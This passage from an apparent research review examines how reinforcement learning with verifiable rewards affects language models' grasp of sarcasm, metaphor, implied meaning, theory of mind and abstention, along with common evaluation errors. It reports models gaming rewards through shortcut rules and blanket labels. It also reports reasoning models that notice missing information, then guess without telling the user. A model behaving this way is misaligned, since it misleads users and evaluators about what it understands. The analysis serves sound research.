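When both stages used the same style, RLVR added 2.9 points to SFT for sarcasm, 8.2 for humor, 7.4 for offense and 7.1 for metaphor. The three larger gains are doubtful. Cheshmi and colleagues also report F1 scores, and a model with accuracy *a* cannot have an F1 above 2*a*/(1 + *a*), a limit it reaches only if it never correctly answers "no". For offense, the reported F1 equals the limit of 0.75. For humor, it is 0.89, just above the limit of 0.88, so there must be a small error somewhere. The trained model was evidently labeling almost every meme offensive and almost every meme funny, which scores well because most memes in the collection have those labels. For metaphor,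 the reported F1 of 0.80 is also close to the limit of 0.82.

Only the sarcasm scores clearly show that a model can tell one kind of item from the other. Training on humor transferred strongly to sarcasm, with imitation followed by RLVR scoring 12.4 points higher than RLVR alone. Training on offense transferred weakly, with a corresponding gain of 1.1 points. Training on other styles improved metaphor scores little. With 5,000 training examples in total, a model trained on all four styles scored 3.7 points higher on sarcasm than a model trained only on sarcasm, but 3.3 points lower on metaphor than one trained only on metaphor. "Figurative language" may therefore be too broad a category for training, and a model that has learned to spot sarcasm may be little better at metaphor.

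Sarcasm in speech also depends on tone and expression. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on English video clips from one collection and Chinese clips from stand-up comedy. After imitation training, RLVR raised the model's F1 score from 69.1 to 70.2 in English and from 69.8 to 75.9 in Chinese, but only the Chinese gain was statistically significant.

Rewarding correct labels did not make the model's reasons more truthful. An automatic grader scored how well the clips supported the evidence the model cited, such as an eye roll, and this score fell slightly after RLVR in both languages. Li and colleagues then added a reward for citing evidence that the clip supports. On visual evidence in English, human raters preferred the resulting explanations 55% of the time, preferred those from ordinary RLVR 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But the model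 also called sincere remarks sarcastic more often. As with the memes, outcome rewards led a model to see too much figurative meaning.

### Implied meaning, with the model as its own judge

People usually have to write the correct answers to questions about implied meaning. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write them instead. The model invents a situation, a question about what someone means and a target answer, then judges whether the item is clear and depends on implied meaning. Qwen3-14B produced 6,000 usable items this way, and the researchers kept the half it rated most confidently.

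The next stage teaches reasoning similar to that in the Rational Speech Act model. The researchers prompt the model to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. They keep the responses that reach the target answer and train the model to produce them without the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards new answers that the model itself judges to match the target. The model's judgments agreed with the human consensus on 80 of 100 examples, so the reward is often wrong.

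The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy, averaged over three training runs. PragMega covers many kinds of implied meaning, and Ludwig covers indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. MetoQA tests metonymy, in which a speaker names one thing to refer to another, as in "the White House denied it".

| | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| After SFT | 84.6 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
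| After RL | 86.0 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The model ended up close to human performance, but 4.3 points of its 4.9-point average gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points to this model, 2.0 to a Gemma model and 0.8 to gpt-oss-20b. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outcome rewards don't harm interpretation than that they improve it much.

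The kind of reasoning mattered more, which fits the strategy account. In one run, Park and colleagues kept both training stages but replaced the comparison with a general instruction to reason about meaning in context. The average gain was 3.0 points, versus 5.5 with the full method. On PragMega, the full method also reduced the errors that GPT-4.1-mini classed as too literal from 30 to 15, but it did not reduce inferences that the context did not support.

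Scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. On a general knowledge test, the 8B model fell from 71.6 to 70.7 and the 14B model rose from 72.9 to 75.1. Mathematics scores changed by less than half a point, but these were pass@8 scores, which can stay level even when accuracy on a single attempt falls considerably.

### Theory of mind and its shortcuts

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained on questions about beliefs could earn outcome rewards without learning much about minds. Such questions seem ideal for outcome rewards because a question like "Where will Sally look for her marble?" has one right answer.

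Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on stories from HiToM and a similar collection, ExploreToM. The 1.5B model's accuracy on HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied parts of the prompt. The researchers call this "reasoning collapse" and report it in all models of 3B or less, while the 7B models kept writing out who believed what. The evidence for collapse is less clear in the 3B model, since GPT-4.1 rated its shorter reasoning 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for the original.

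Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers worked just as well on these tests. It brought the 7B model to 87.3% on HiToM, compared with 83.3% for reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning cut scores on school mathematics to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them intact. The fine-tuned models may still be able to do arithmetic but have stopped writing out their working.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7B model on seven combinations of the HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM datasets. Training only on FANToM, which consists of conversations, raised the model's FANToM score from 27.0% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, close to the untrained model's 59.2%. The HiToM scores were also suspicious. After training on questions with up to three nested beliefs,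 the model answered 94.2% of four-belief questions correctly but only 73.3% of one-belief questions, although the untrained model had done much worse on four-belief questions than on one-belief questions.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found out why in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. A HiToM question might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A solver can ignore Emma and Jack and say where the beans were when Nathan left the room. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions in the test and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. Zhong and colleagues searched eight collections for such rules and for wording that gives away the answer, and found shortcuts in four, including all three that the 2025 studies used for training.

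Training on such data can lower a model's scores on other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM raised a 7B model's score on that benchmark from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its HiToM score from 43.6% to 35.3%. Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect, so the drop came from the data rather than the outcome reward.

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning gave the best results on OpenToM, where the researchers found no shortcuts. The overall score includes first-order questions about what someone believes, second-order questions about what someone thinks another person believes, and questions about attitudes.

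| 7B model | First-order | Second-order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| SFT on answers | 95.0 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| RL without reasoning | 92.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| RL with reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The researchers also changed a few words in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The model trained with reasoning lost 7.9 points and the fine-tuned model lost 17.1, which suggests that the model trained with reasoning relied more on the story's content.

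The shortcuts explain most of the conflict with the 2025 studies, but that doesn't show that small models can learn theory of mind in general. The strongest evidence of transfer to a new test is a gain of about three points on ToMATO, another collection without known shortcuts. After training on OpenToM, the model with reasoning improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, while the fine-tuned model fell to 56.8%. A larger gain on ExploreToM, from 62.0% to 71.0%, is harder to interpret because that collection has shortcuts.

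### One answer key, several reasonable readings

The question of what a remark means can have several reasonable answers, unlike the question of where the marble is. One item in Cheshmi and colleagues' sarcasm data is a post from a Finnish university complaining that "it's too sunny", with a picture of people in sunglasses. The post is labeled sarcastic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as sincere, with the explanation that bright snow can be dazzling, and the researchers treat this as an overly literal mistake. Some careful readers would probably also interpret the post as sincere.

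Suppose that 60% of competent readers find such a post sarcastic and the answer key records the majority view. A model that answers "sarcastic" with probability *q* earns an average reward of *q*, so training pushes *q* towards 1. Checking each answer against a randomly chosen reader doesn't help, because the average reward is then 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is still highest when the model always answers "sarcastic". To preserve the disagreement, developers have to change the kind of answer the model gives. If the model states what share of readers would find the post sarcastic, and loses reward in proportion to the squared error against each reader's verdict, its best answer is 60%. Developers can also reward a model for listing several interpretations or asking which one the speaker meant.

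Current methods mostly avoid ambiguous cases. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR depends on clear, objective labels, and Park and colleagues have the model filter out ambiguous items before training. Leaving out these cases makes the reward more reliable, but the model never practices on remarks where the right response is to be unsure.

The training method in *M³R-Bench* requires an exact match on whether an item is a metaphor, but gives partial credit for naming what the metaphor describes and what it is compared to. This credit depends on how close the model's words are in meaning to the answer key, so "prison" can earn credit where the key has "jail". However, a defensible analysis that differs from the key would still lose reward.

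### Rewards without an answer key

Another approach rewards responses that people would like. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models write a reasoning trace before answering about 7,500 ordinary requests. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each response without comparing it to a reference answer. The researchers also trained a matching version of each model that answered without a reasoning trace. The table shows results after GRPO, with the chat score averaged over three tests.

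| Starting model | Chat, no thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, no thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, after SFT | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, after SFT | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Thinking improved chat scores in all four cases and creative writing scores in three. It sometimes lowered other scores. For example, the version trained from the Qwen base model scored 67.3 on a test of general knowledge with thinking and 72.8 without it. Both models in each pair had the same kind of reward, so these comparisons isolate the effect of training a model to think.

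Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics, which scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing. The comparison shows that long reasoning need not make a model bad at conversation if the reward favors good conversation. It is weaker evidence that training on mathematics does harm, because the higher-scoring models had just been trained on conversational requests.

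None of their tests isolates the understanding of figurative language. A preference reward might favor a reply that catches the irony in "great timing", but it might equally favor a longer or more polite reply that misses it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) develops learned rewards for tasks where an exact reference answer is missing or inadequate. It notes that a model cannot directly manipulate an exact check. A learned judge lacks some of that protection. It can also reproduce majority preferences, so removing the reference answer does not by itself teach a model that a remark has two reasonable readings.

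## Measurement errors that can create or hide a decline

Many of the changes reported so far are only a few points, and how researchers run a test can change a score by that much or more. Some measurement errors make a model look worse after training than it is, while others hide a real loss.

### Unequal conditions before and after training

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rechecked 14 published mathematics scores by retesting the seven RLVR-trained models that had earned them. They gave every model the same token budget, family of prompts and answer checker, and averaged its score over 32 separate attempts at each problem. Eight scores came out lower than published and six higher. The largest fall was for a small model called Open-RS3, from 46.70 to 30.94 on AIME 2024. That competition has only 30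 problems, so the published score amounts to 14 right answers.

These are scores after training, so they don't show how much of each gain remained. But four of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 31.15 on AIME 2024 under the matched conditions. Subtracting 31.15 from each of the four scores gives that model's improvement over its starting point.

| Model | Published score | Matched score | Lead using published score | Lead using matched score |
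|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.6 | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +8.2 | +0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | +12.0 | +7.4 |
| Nemotron (version 1) | 48.13 | 45.62 | +17.0 | +14.5 |

Two of the leads disappear and two remain, one of them almost unchanged. So RLVR clearly can improve models' mathematics performance, but a published score is a poor guide to how much. An inflated gain also makes any side effect look smaller in measures that divide by that gain, such as the Transferability Index.

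The score before training can be wrong too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or standardized evaluations did. Several trained models scored below the properly measured starting model. One of the papers reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. It put the starting score at about 49%, but other groups had measured about 64%, so up to 15 of those points could come from the low starting score. Likely causes of the low scores include prompt format, token limits, sampling settings and how the scorer extracts answers. However, Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun both versions of each model, and better test conditions might have raised the trained models' scores as well.

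A starting score that understates a model's ability can hide a decline. Suppose a base model understands 80% of ironic remarks but scores 65% because it rambles and the scorer misses some of its correct answers. If training teaches it to answer clearly but cuts its understanding to 75%, its score rises by ten points.

Extraction failures after training have the opposite effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Greek. One of them failed 70% of the time to write the answer line needed for scoring, even though it had written a reasoning trace in Greek. Extra training on the format cut the rate to 26%. A base model failed in this way only 3.4% of the time on an English version of the test. This is an extreme case, but the HaluEval scores of zero after supervised fine-tuning probably had a similar cause.

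How a token limit skews a comparison depends on which version writes longer answers. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues found a median output of 1,114 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16,363 for the model DeepSeek distilled from it, and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, which is the distilled model after reinforcement learning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the distilled model's answers but fewer than half of DeepScaleR's, making distillation look more harmful and reinforcement learning more helpful than they were.

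Training can also make a model leave fewer questions unanswered. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, compared with 76 for a distilled version and 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The three models were almost equally accurate on the questions they all attempted, at 17.4%, 17.5% and 17.1%. On a multiple-choice test, answering more questions can hide a decline. If a model leaves 20 of 100 four-option questions blank before training and guesses at them afterward, it gains about five points even if its understanding has not improved.

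### Metaphor tests that models can pass by comparing words

Some tests let a model find the right answer without understanding the figurative expression, as the theory-of-mind shortcuts and the altered puns showed. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri looked for this problem in the five collections of sentence pairs they used to test inferences involving metaphor. In four of the collections, many items pair an existing sentence with a copy that has a few words changed. One item pairs "Came the Spring with all its blunder" with the same line ending in "splendor". A model can reject the second line just by noticing that "blunder" and "splendor" have very different meanings.

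The researchers had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, which also made the two sentences in each pair less alike. They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, their best model.

| Collection | Accuracy, metaphorical → literal | Edit distance, metaphorical → literal |
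|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 → 88.6 | 6 → 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 → 87.6 | 12 → 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 → 88.6 | 101 → 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 → 86.7 | 24 → 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 → 80.6 | 27 → 36 |

Accuracy was lower on the literal versions in all five collections, though it should have been higher if metaphor made these items hard. It fell most in the two collections whose original sentences were most alike, which were also the two with the highest scores. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length influence performance more than the presence of a metaphor does.

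The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Overlap and length changed together, and some of the rewritten items were faulty. In one, "She was Chanel's muse" was changed to say that she had worked as a model, so the original answer no longer applied. Meta4XNLI, which uses naturally written text, also fits the theory poorly. Its sentences are the longest and the least alike, yet the model got 90.5% of its items right.

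Even so, a model that lost some of its understanding of metaphor could keep a steady score by detecting that two sentences differ by one word. A test with this overlap is therefore more likely to hide a decline than to create a false one.

### Recalled idioms

Memorization can inflate idiom scores in the same way. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested whether models recall idioms or work them out, using a collection of 64,660 idioms in six languages. A model had to pick each idiom's meaning from five options and got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in three different orders. To find out which idioms a model had memorized, the researchers removed each idiom's last word, as in "every cloud has a silver", and checked whether the model could supply "lining". They left out idioms whose last word was easy to guess from part of the phrase.

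All four models tested this way did better on memorized idioms in every language. In English, Qwen2.5-32B got 93.4% of its memorized idioms right and 77.6% of the others, while GPT-4o got 96.4% and 90.4%. But 77.6% is far above chance, so the models must also have worked out some meanings. They did better on idioms whose meanings they rated as easier to infer from the words. They also did better when given an example sentence, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 84.9% to 93.9% in English and from 51.5% to 82.1% in Korean.

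The gap between idioms that a model can complete and those it can't may overstate the role of memory. The idioms it can complete are probably more common, so the model has had more chances to learn what they mean. Also, completing "every cloud has a silver lining" shows only that the model has stored the wording.

If a model has memorized most of the idioms in a test, its overall score can hide a substantial decline on the rest. Qwen2.5-32B had memorized 74% of the English idioms that passed the researchers' filter. If training didn't change its accuracy on those but cut accuracy on the remaining 26% by ten points, the overall score would fall by only 2.6 points.

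Models may also have memorized the test items. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each mathematics problem and asked them to complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems from MATH-500 but none from the newer AIME 2025. Researchers could run a similar check on old collections of idioms and puns.

An automatic grader can also lack the knowledge it is meant to test. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well Korean and Turkish idioms came across in sentences that models had written. Its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.13, but at 0.78 when the prompt included the idiom's meaning. Random grading errors make real differences look smaller. At the error rates Narad and colleagues found for their joke grader, a true decline of ten points would be measured as about eight.

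### Thinking switched off

A comparison can be misleading if only the later model has thinking turned on. In Tu and colleagues' audit, the same Qwen3-8B weights scored 25.4 on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 77.3 with it on.

On idioms, turning thinking on or off can reverse the conclusion. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from it. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 in all six languages with thinking on, and worse in all six with thinking off. They suggest that the training behind QwQ's gains in mathematics and code may also have caused some forgetting. That is possible, but QwQ had learned to answer after a reasoning trace, and the researchers used a workaround to make it skip the trace, so some of the loss may come from answering in an unfamiliar way.

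A tight limit on output can have the same effect as switching thinking off. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri limited replies to five tokens, even with the prompt that told models to reason step by step. That prompt could supply examples and detailed instructions, but the models could not write out any reasoning. Its small benefit for Qwen2.5-72B is therefore not evidence that reasoning helps little with metaphor.

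*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) presents a test of implied meaning that has a similar limitation. The test contains 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Chinese, covering metaphor, irony, humor, indirect requests and other kinds of meaning. Some items are short scenarios written for testing, and others use dialogue from television comedies. The researchers tested eight models with built-in reasoning turned off or down to a minimum and output limited to 1,024 tokens.

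The table shows average accuracy in English on the three kinds of item that appear in both the written scenarios and the comedy dialogue: humor, irony and remarks that openly break one of Grice's rules.

| | Written scenarios | Comedy dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 39.4 |
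| Native speakers | – | 76.7 |

Every model did worse on the dialogue, in both Chinese and English. Most scored below the native speakers, but Gemini outscored the speakers in English on all three kinds of item. Models from Chinese developers did somewhat better in Chinese than in English, while the others scored about ten points lower in Chinese on average.

When models were wrong, they usually chose the literal reading, which made up 79% of their errors on the English scenarios. On the dialogue, literal readings made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. Asking models to reason step by step raised the literal share of errors on the English scenarios to 80%, while asking about the speaker's thoughts and intentions lowered it to 73%. But step-by-step reasoning also slightly reduced the total number of errors, so literal errors stayed at roughly 20% of answers. A rising share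 of literal errors can therefore make a model look more literal-minded when it is mostly making fewer errors of other kinds.

These results don't show whether RLVR weakened the models, because Cao and colleagues set out to compare languages, settings and prompts and did not test any model before and after reinforcement learning. Turning thinking down made sense for comparing prompts, but the reasoning models' scores therefore don't reflect normal use. Most tasks also have only 20 to 25 items per language. When scores are around 85% on 20 items, two independent scores must differ by about 22 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Gemini scored 98% on written metaphors, which leaves almost no room to detect an improvement, and the test might miss a loss confined to harder metaphors.

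### How large a change has to be

Many tests of figurative language have only a few hundred items. The metaphor portion of FLUTE, for example, has 248. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of a score, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of similar items. Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of items:

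standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

A score of 92% on 250 items has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 250) = 0.0172, or 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, or 2.4 points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 4.8 points, to be distinguishable at the 95% level.

Most changes of one to three points on such a test are therefore uninformative. Two equally good models would score two or more points apart about 40% of the time, and a real three-point decline would produce a measured drop above the 4.8-point threshold only about one time in four. Lowering the threshold to one point would take roughly 5,700 items.

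Testing both versions on the same items helps, because the luck of drawing easy or hard items affects both scores in much the same way. If the two models' results have a correlation of ρ and each score has a standard error of *SE*, the error of the difference becomes:

*SE* · √[2(1 − ρ)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference between two scores equals the error of a single score, and the threshold for 250 items falls from 4.8 points to 3.4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that these two errors are roughly equal for most pairs of models on many tests. Two checkpoints of one model may well be more strongly correlated, which would lower the threshold further.

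When the model is tested on the same items before and after training, researchers can also count how many answers changed. Suppose a model gets 230 of 250 items right before training and 223 afterward, a fall of 2.8 points. If it lost seven items and gained none, the evidence for a decline is fairly strong, since seven changes would all go the same way by chance only one time in 64. If it lost 17 and gained 10, the fall is the same, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about a quarter of the time.

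Averaging several attempts at each item removes much of the noise that remains after pairing. For a model that solves half of a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points if the scores are treated as independent, 8 points if they are paired by item, and 2 to 4 points if they are both paired and averaged.

Repeated attempts at one item and several questions about one text do not count as independent items. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. The same caution applies to Kou and colleagues' repeated scoring of the OLMo-3 checkpoints. Researchers who treat related results as independent will too often mistake noise for a real decline or gain.

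*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 250-item test, the threshold for independent scores would be between 8 and 12 points. Results also vary between training runs, even with the same data and method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated that confirming an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per condition, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Adding test items does not reduce this variation, because it only makes the measurement of each run more precise.

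### Controls for a fair test

- Compare checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning, and repeat the training several times if possible.
- Give both versions the same token budget, sampling settings, answer checker and number of attempts, with prompts that each can follow.
- Test both versions with thinking off and with thinking on.
- Report unanswered and cut-off items separately from wrong answers.
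- Use the same items for both versions, count the items gained and lost, and treat related items as a group.
- Compare the earlier version with itself first, since any difference there must be noise.
- Include new items with little word overlap, literal uses of the same phrases, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.
- Have people check a sample of both versions' errors for disputed labels, without knowing which version made them.

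## What the findings mean for models given ambiguous requests

Nearly all the tests of interpretation described so far have one correct answer per item, so a model does well if it finds the most likely meaning. People's requests are often ambiguous, so an assistant also has to notice when more than one meaning is possible, and ask or decline to guess when a wrong guess would matter.

Suppose a user types, "Book us a table for Friday, somewhere that won't break the bank." A model that understands the idiom will look for a cheap restaurant, but the user hasn't said how many people are coming. The model might overlook this and book for two because many bookings are for two. Or it might note the missing number in its reasoning trace and still book for two without telling the user. In both cases it would get full marks on a test of idioms, even if the user needed a table for six.

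### Finding the likely meaning

Models still misjudge what people likely mean, sometimes because they are too ready to look past the literal meaning. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested twelve models on questions whose point depends on who is asking and where. In one item, a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open, drafty window. The model has to choose "Please close the window" over four other interpretations, including an offer to turn on the heater and a sincere question about the host's comfort.

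On 400 difficult items, the models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. (The paper's text gives 76% for GPT-4o, but its table gives 62%.) The real gap is probably smaller. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same interpretation, so the annotators were bound to average at least 80%. They also picked many of the difficult items because people had disagreed with the interpretation GPT-4o wrote, which puts models that interpret language similarly at a disadvantage.

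The results provide little evidence about the effects of reasoning training. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 62%, and its general-purpose model, V3, scored 60%. When prompted to give an explanation first, R1 scored 60% and V3 scored 61%.

Typical errors came from reading too much into the context. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, whether they need help carrying them. People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Such a model might treat a polite question about a budget as a complaint and start cutting the budget. Better prompts helped the smaller models but made little difference to the larger ones. GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set of items rose from 41% to 73%. The most effective prompt told models to consider the literal question, the context and the speaker's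 intent in turn.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and supplies the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern recent events. A response counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, points out the problem, asks for clarification or covers several possibilities. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

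Two reasoning models abstained less often than the models they were built from, by an average of 24 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of these questions, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 abstained on 46%. Qwen2.5-32B abstained on 71%, and s1.1, which was built from it, abstained on 43%.

Reinforcement learning did not cause this drop, because neither model was trained with it. Both learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. They also think before answering, which the original models do not, so the drop combines the effects of imitation and thinking. The test procedure may have increased s1.1's drop. The researchers inserted "Final Answer:" after each reasoning trace, and a model that has to continue from there is unlikely to ask a question.

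Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence about RLVR because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The table shows how often each checkpoint abstained when it should have.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention. Abstention declined in both the 8B and 70B models, but by only one or two points, and each result comes from a single training run. This is also a weak test of RLVR, since the same training stage raised the 8B model's accuracy on answerable questions by only one point and left the 70B model's unchanged. A longer stage might have had a larger effect. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with extensive reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, as often as Llama 3.3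 70B. OpenAI has not released an earlier checkpoint of o1 for comparison.

The category closest to pragmatic inference is underspecified intent, in which the question does not make clear what the user wants. For example, given the question "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", Qwen2.5-32B sensibly asked which team "we" referred to. Kirichenko and colleagues give a figure for this category for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which abstained on 82% of such questions, compared with 69% of those with missing facts and 53% of those with false premises. However, the category includes nonsense such as "doable computer circle forest", which is probably easier to recognize than a genuine ambiguity.

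The researchers plot the effect of each Tülu 3 stage on underspecified intent but do not give the numbers. The declines of one and two points are averages over every kind of question, so they are not evidence that RLVR makes a model worse at noticing an unclear request.

A model can detect that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. The researchers gave s1.1 a problem about the speed of a sliding ladder after removing the background information. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote repeatedly that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried lengths that might fit the four answer options and gave one of the options as its final answer, without mentioning the missing length. Across the datasets, reasoning traces expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did.

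Instructions in the system prompt to question unclear requests made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. Both therefore have some ability to recognize unclear requests that they don't use without such instructions.

### Why a checked answer rewards guessing

Theory gives good reason to expect RLVR to discourage abstention. In the usual setup, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining, however unsure the model is. Almost all the training problems also have an answer. Under Cheng and colleagues' theory, no training prompt supports asking for clarification as a strategy, so training should make it rarer even where it would be the best response.

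The obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems and earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, its average reward for answering is:

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

This is positive when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). The model was right 70.1% of the time before training, so the threshold was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

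The penalty changed how willing the model was to answer in general, but didn't teach it to answer easy problems and decline hard ones, as a penalty near the threshold ideally would. With penalties below the threshold, the model declined 1% to 3% of problems after 100 steps, about the same as before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it answered 94%. At four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty that high, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than about 90% sure, but it should have been that sure of many of those problems.

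Training on both answerable and unanswerable questions works better. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) first compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning trace and then carried on. In a small study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

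The researchers then used GRPO to train four small reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Their new reward, called SURE, penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the trace, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and then rightly declines, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92. The penalty is zero if no sentence mentions a gap. A wrong guess earns 0.5 if the model never mentioned the missing information and less if it did, so the reward encourages a model that is going to guess anyway not to mention the gap.

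The table compares SURE with two simpler rewards. The abstention figures cover the three 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench questions. The trace lengths are averages that also include an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Abstention, subjective or false-premise questions | Abstention, other questions | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
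| No further training | 46% | 69% | 1,261 |
| Right response only | 73% | 85% | 1,170 |
| Right response, with a length penalty | 73% | 84% | 243 |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 591 |

All three rewards improved abstention. The plain reward for a right response improved it more than SURE did but barely shortened the reasoning, so shorter reasoning did not cause the models to abstain. SURE's main advantage was efficiency, as it shortened the traces by 44% overall. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points with SURE, nine with the simple length penalty, and two with the plain reward.

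These results suggest that outcome rewards don't have to produce a model that guesses. That depends on whether the training includes questions that the model should not answer. The drawback is that the model may also decline answerable questions. On one set of test questions, the Qwen model trained with SURE declined 18% of these, along with 83% of the unanswerable ones, up from 79%. The training and test prompts also included a warning that information might be missing, which users rarely give.

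### Deciding whether to ask

A good assistant does not ask about every detail missing from a request. If a colleague always means the main office when she says "the office", asking which office she means wastes her time. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn what a particular speaker means by such phrases.

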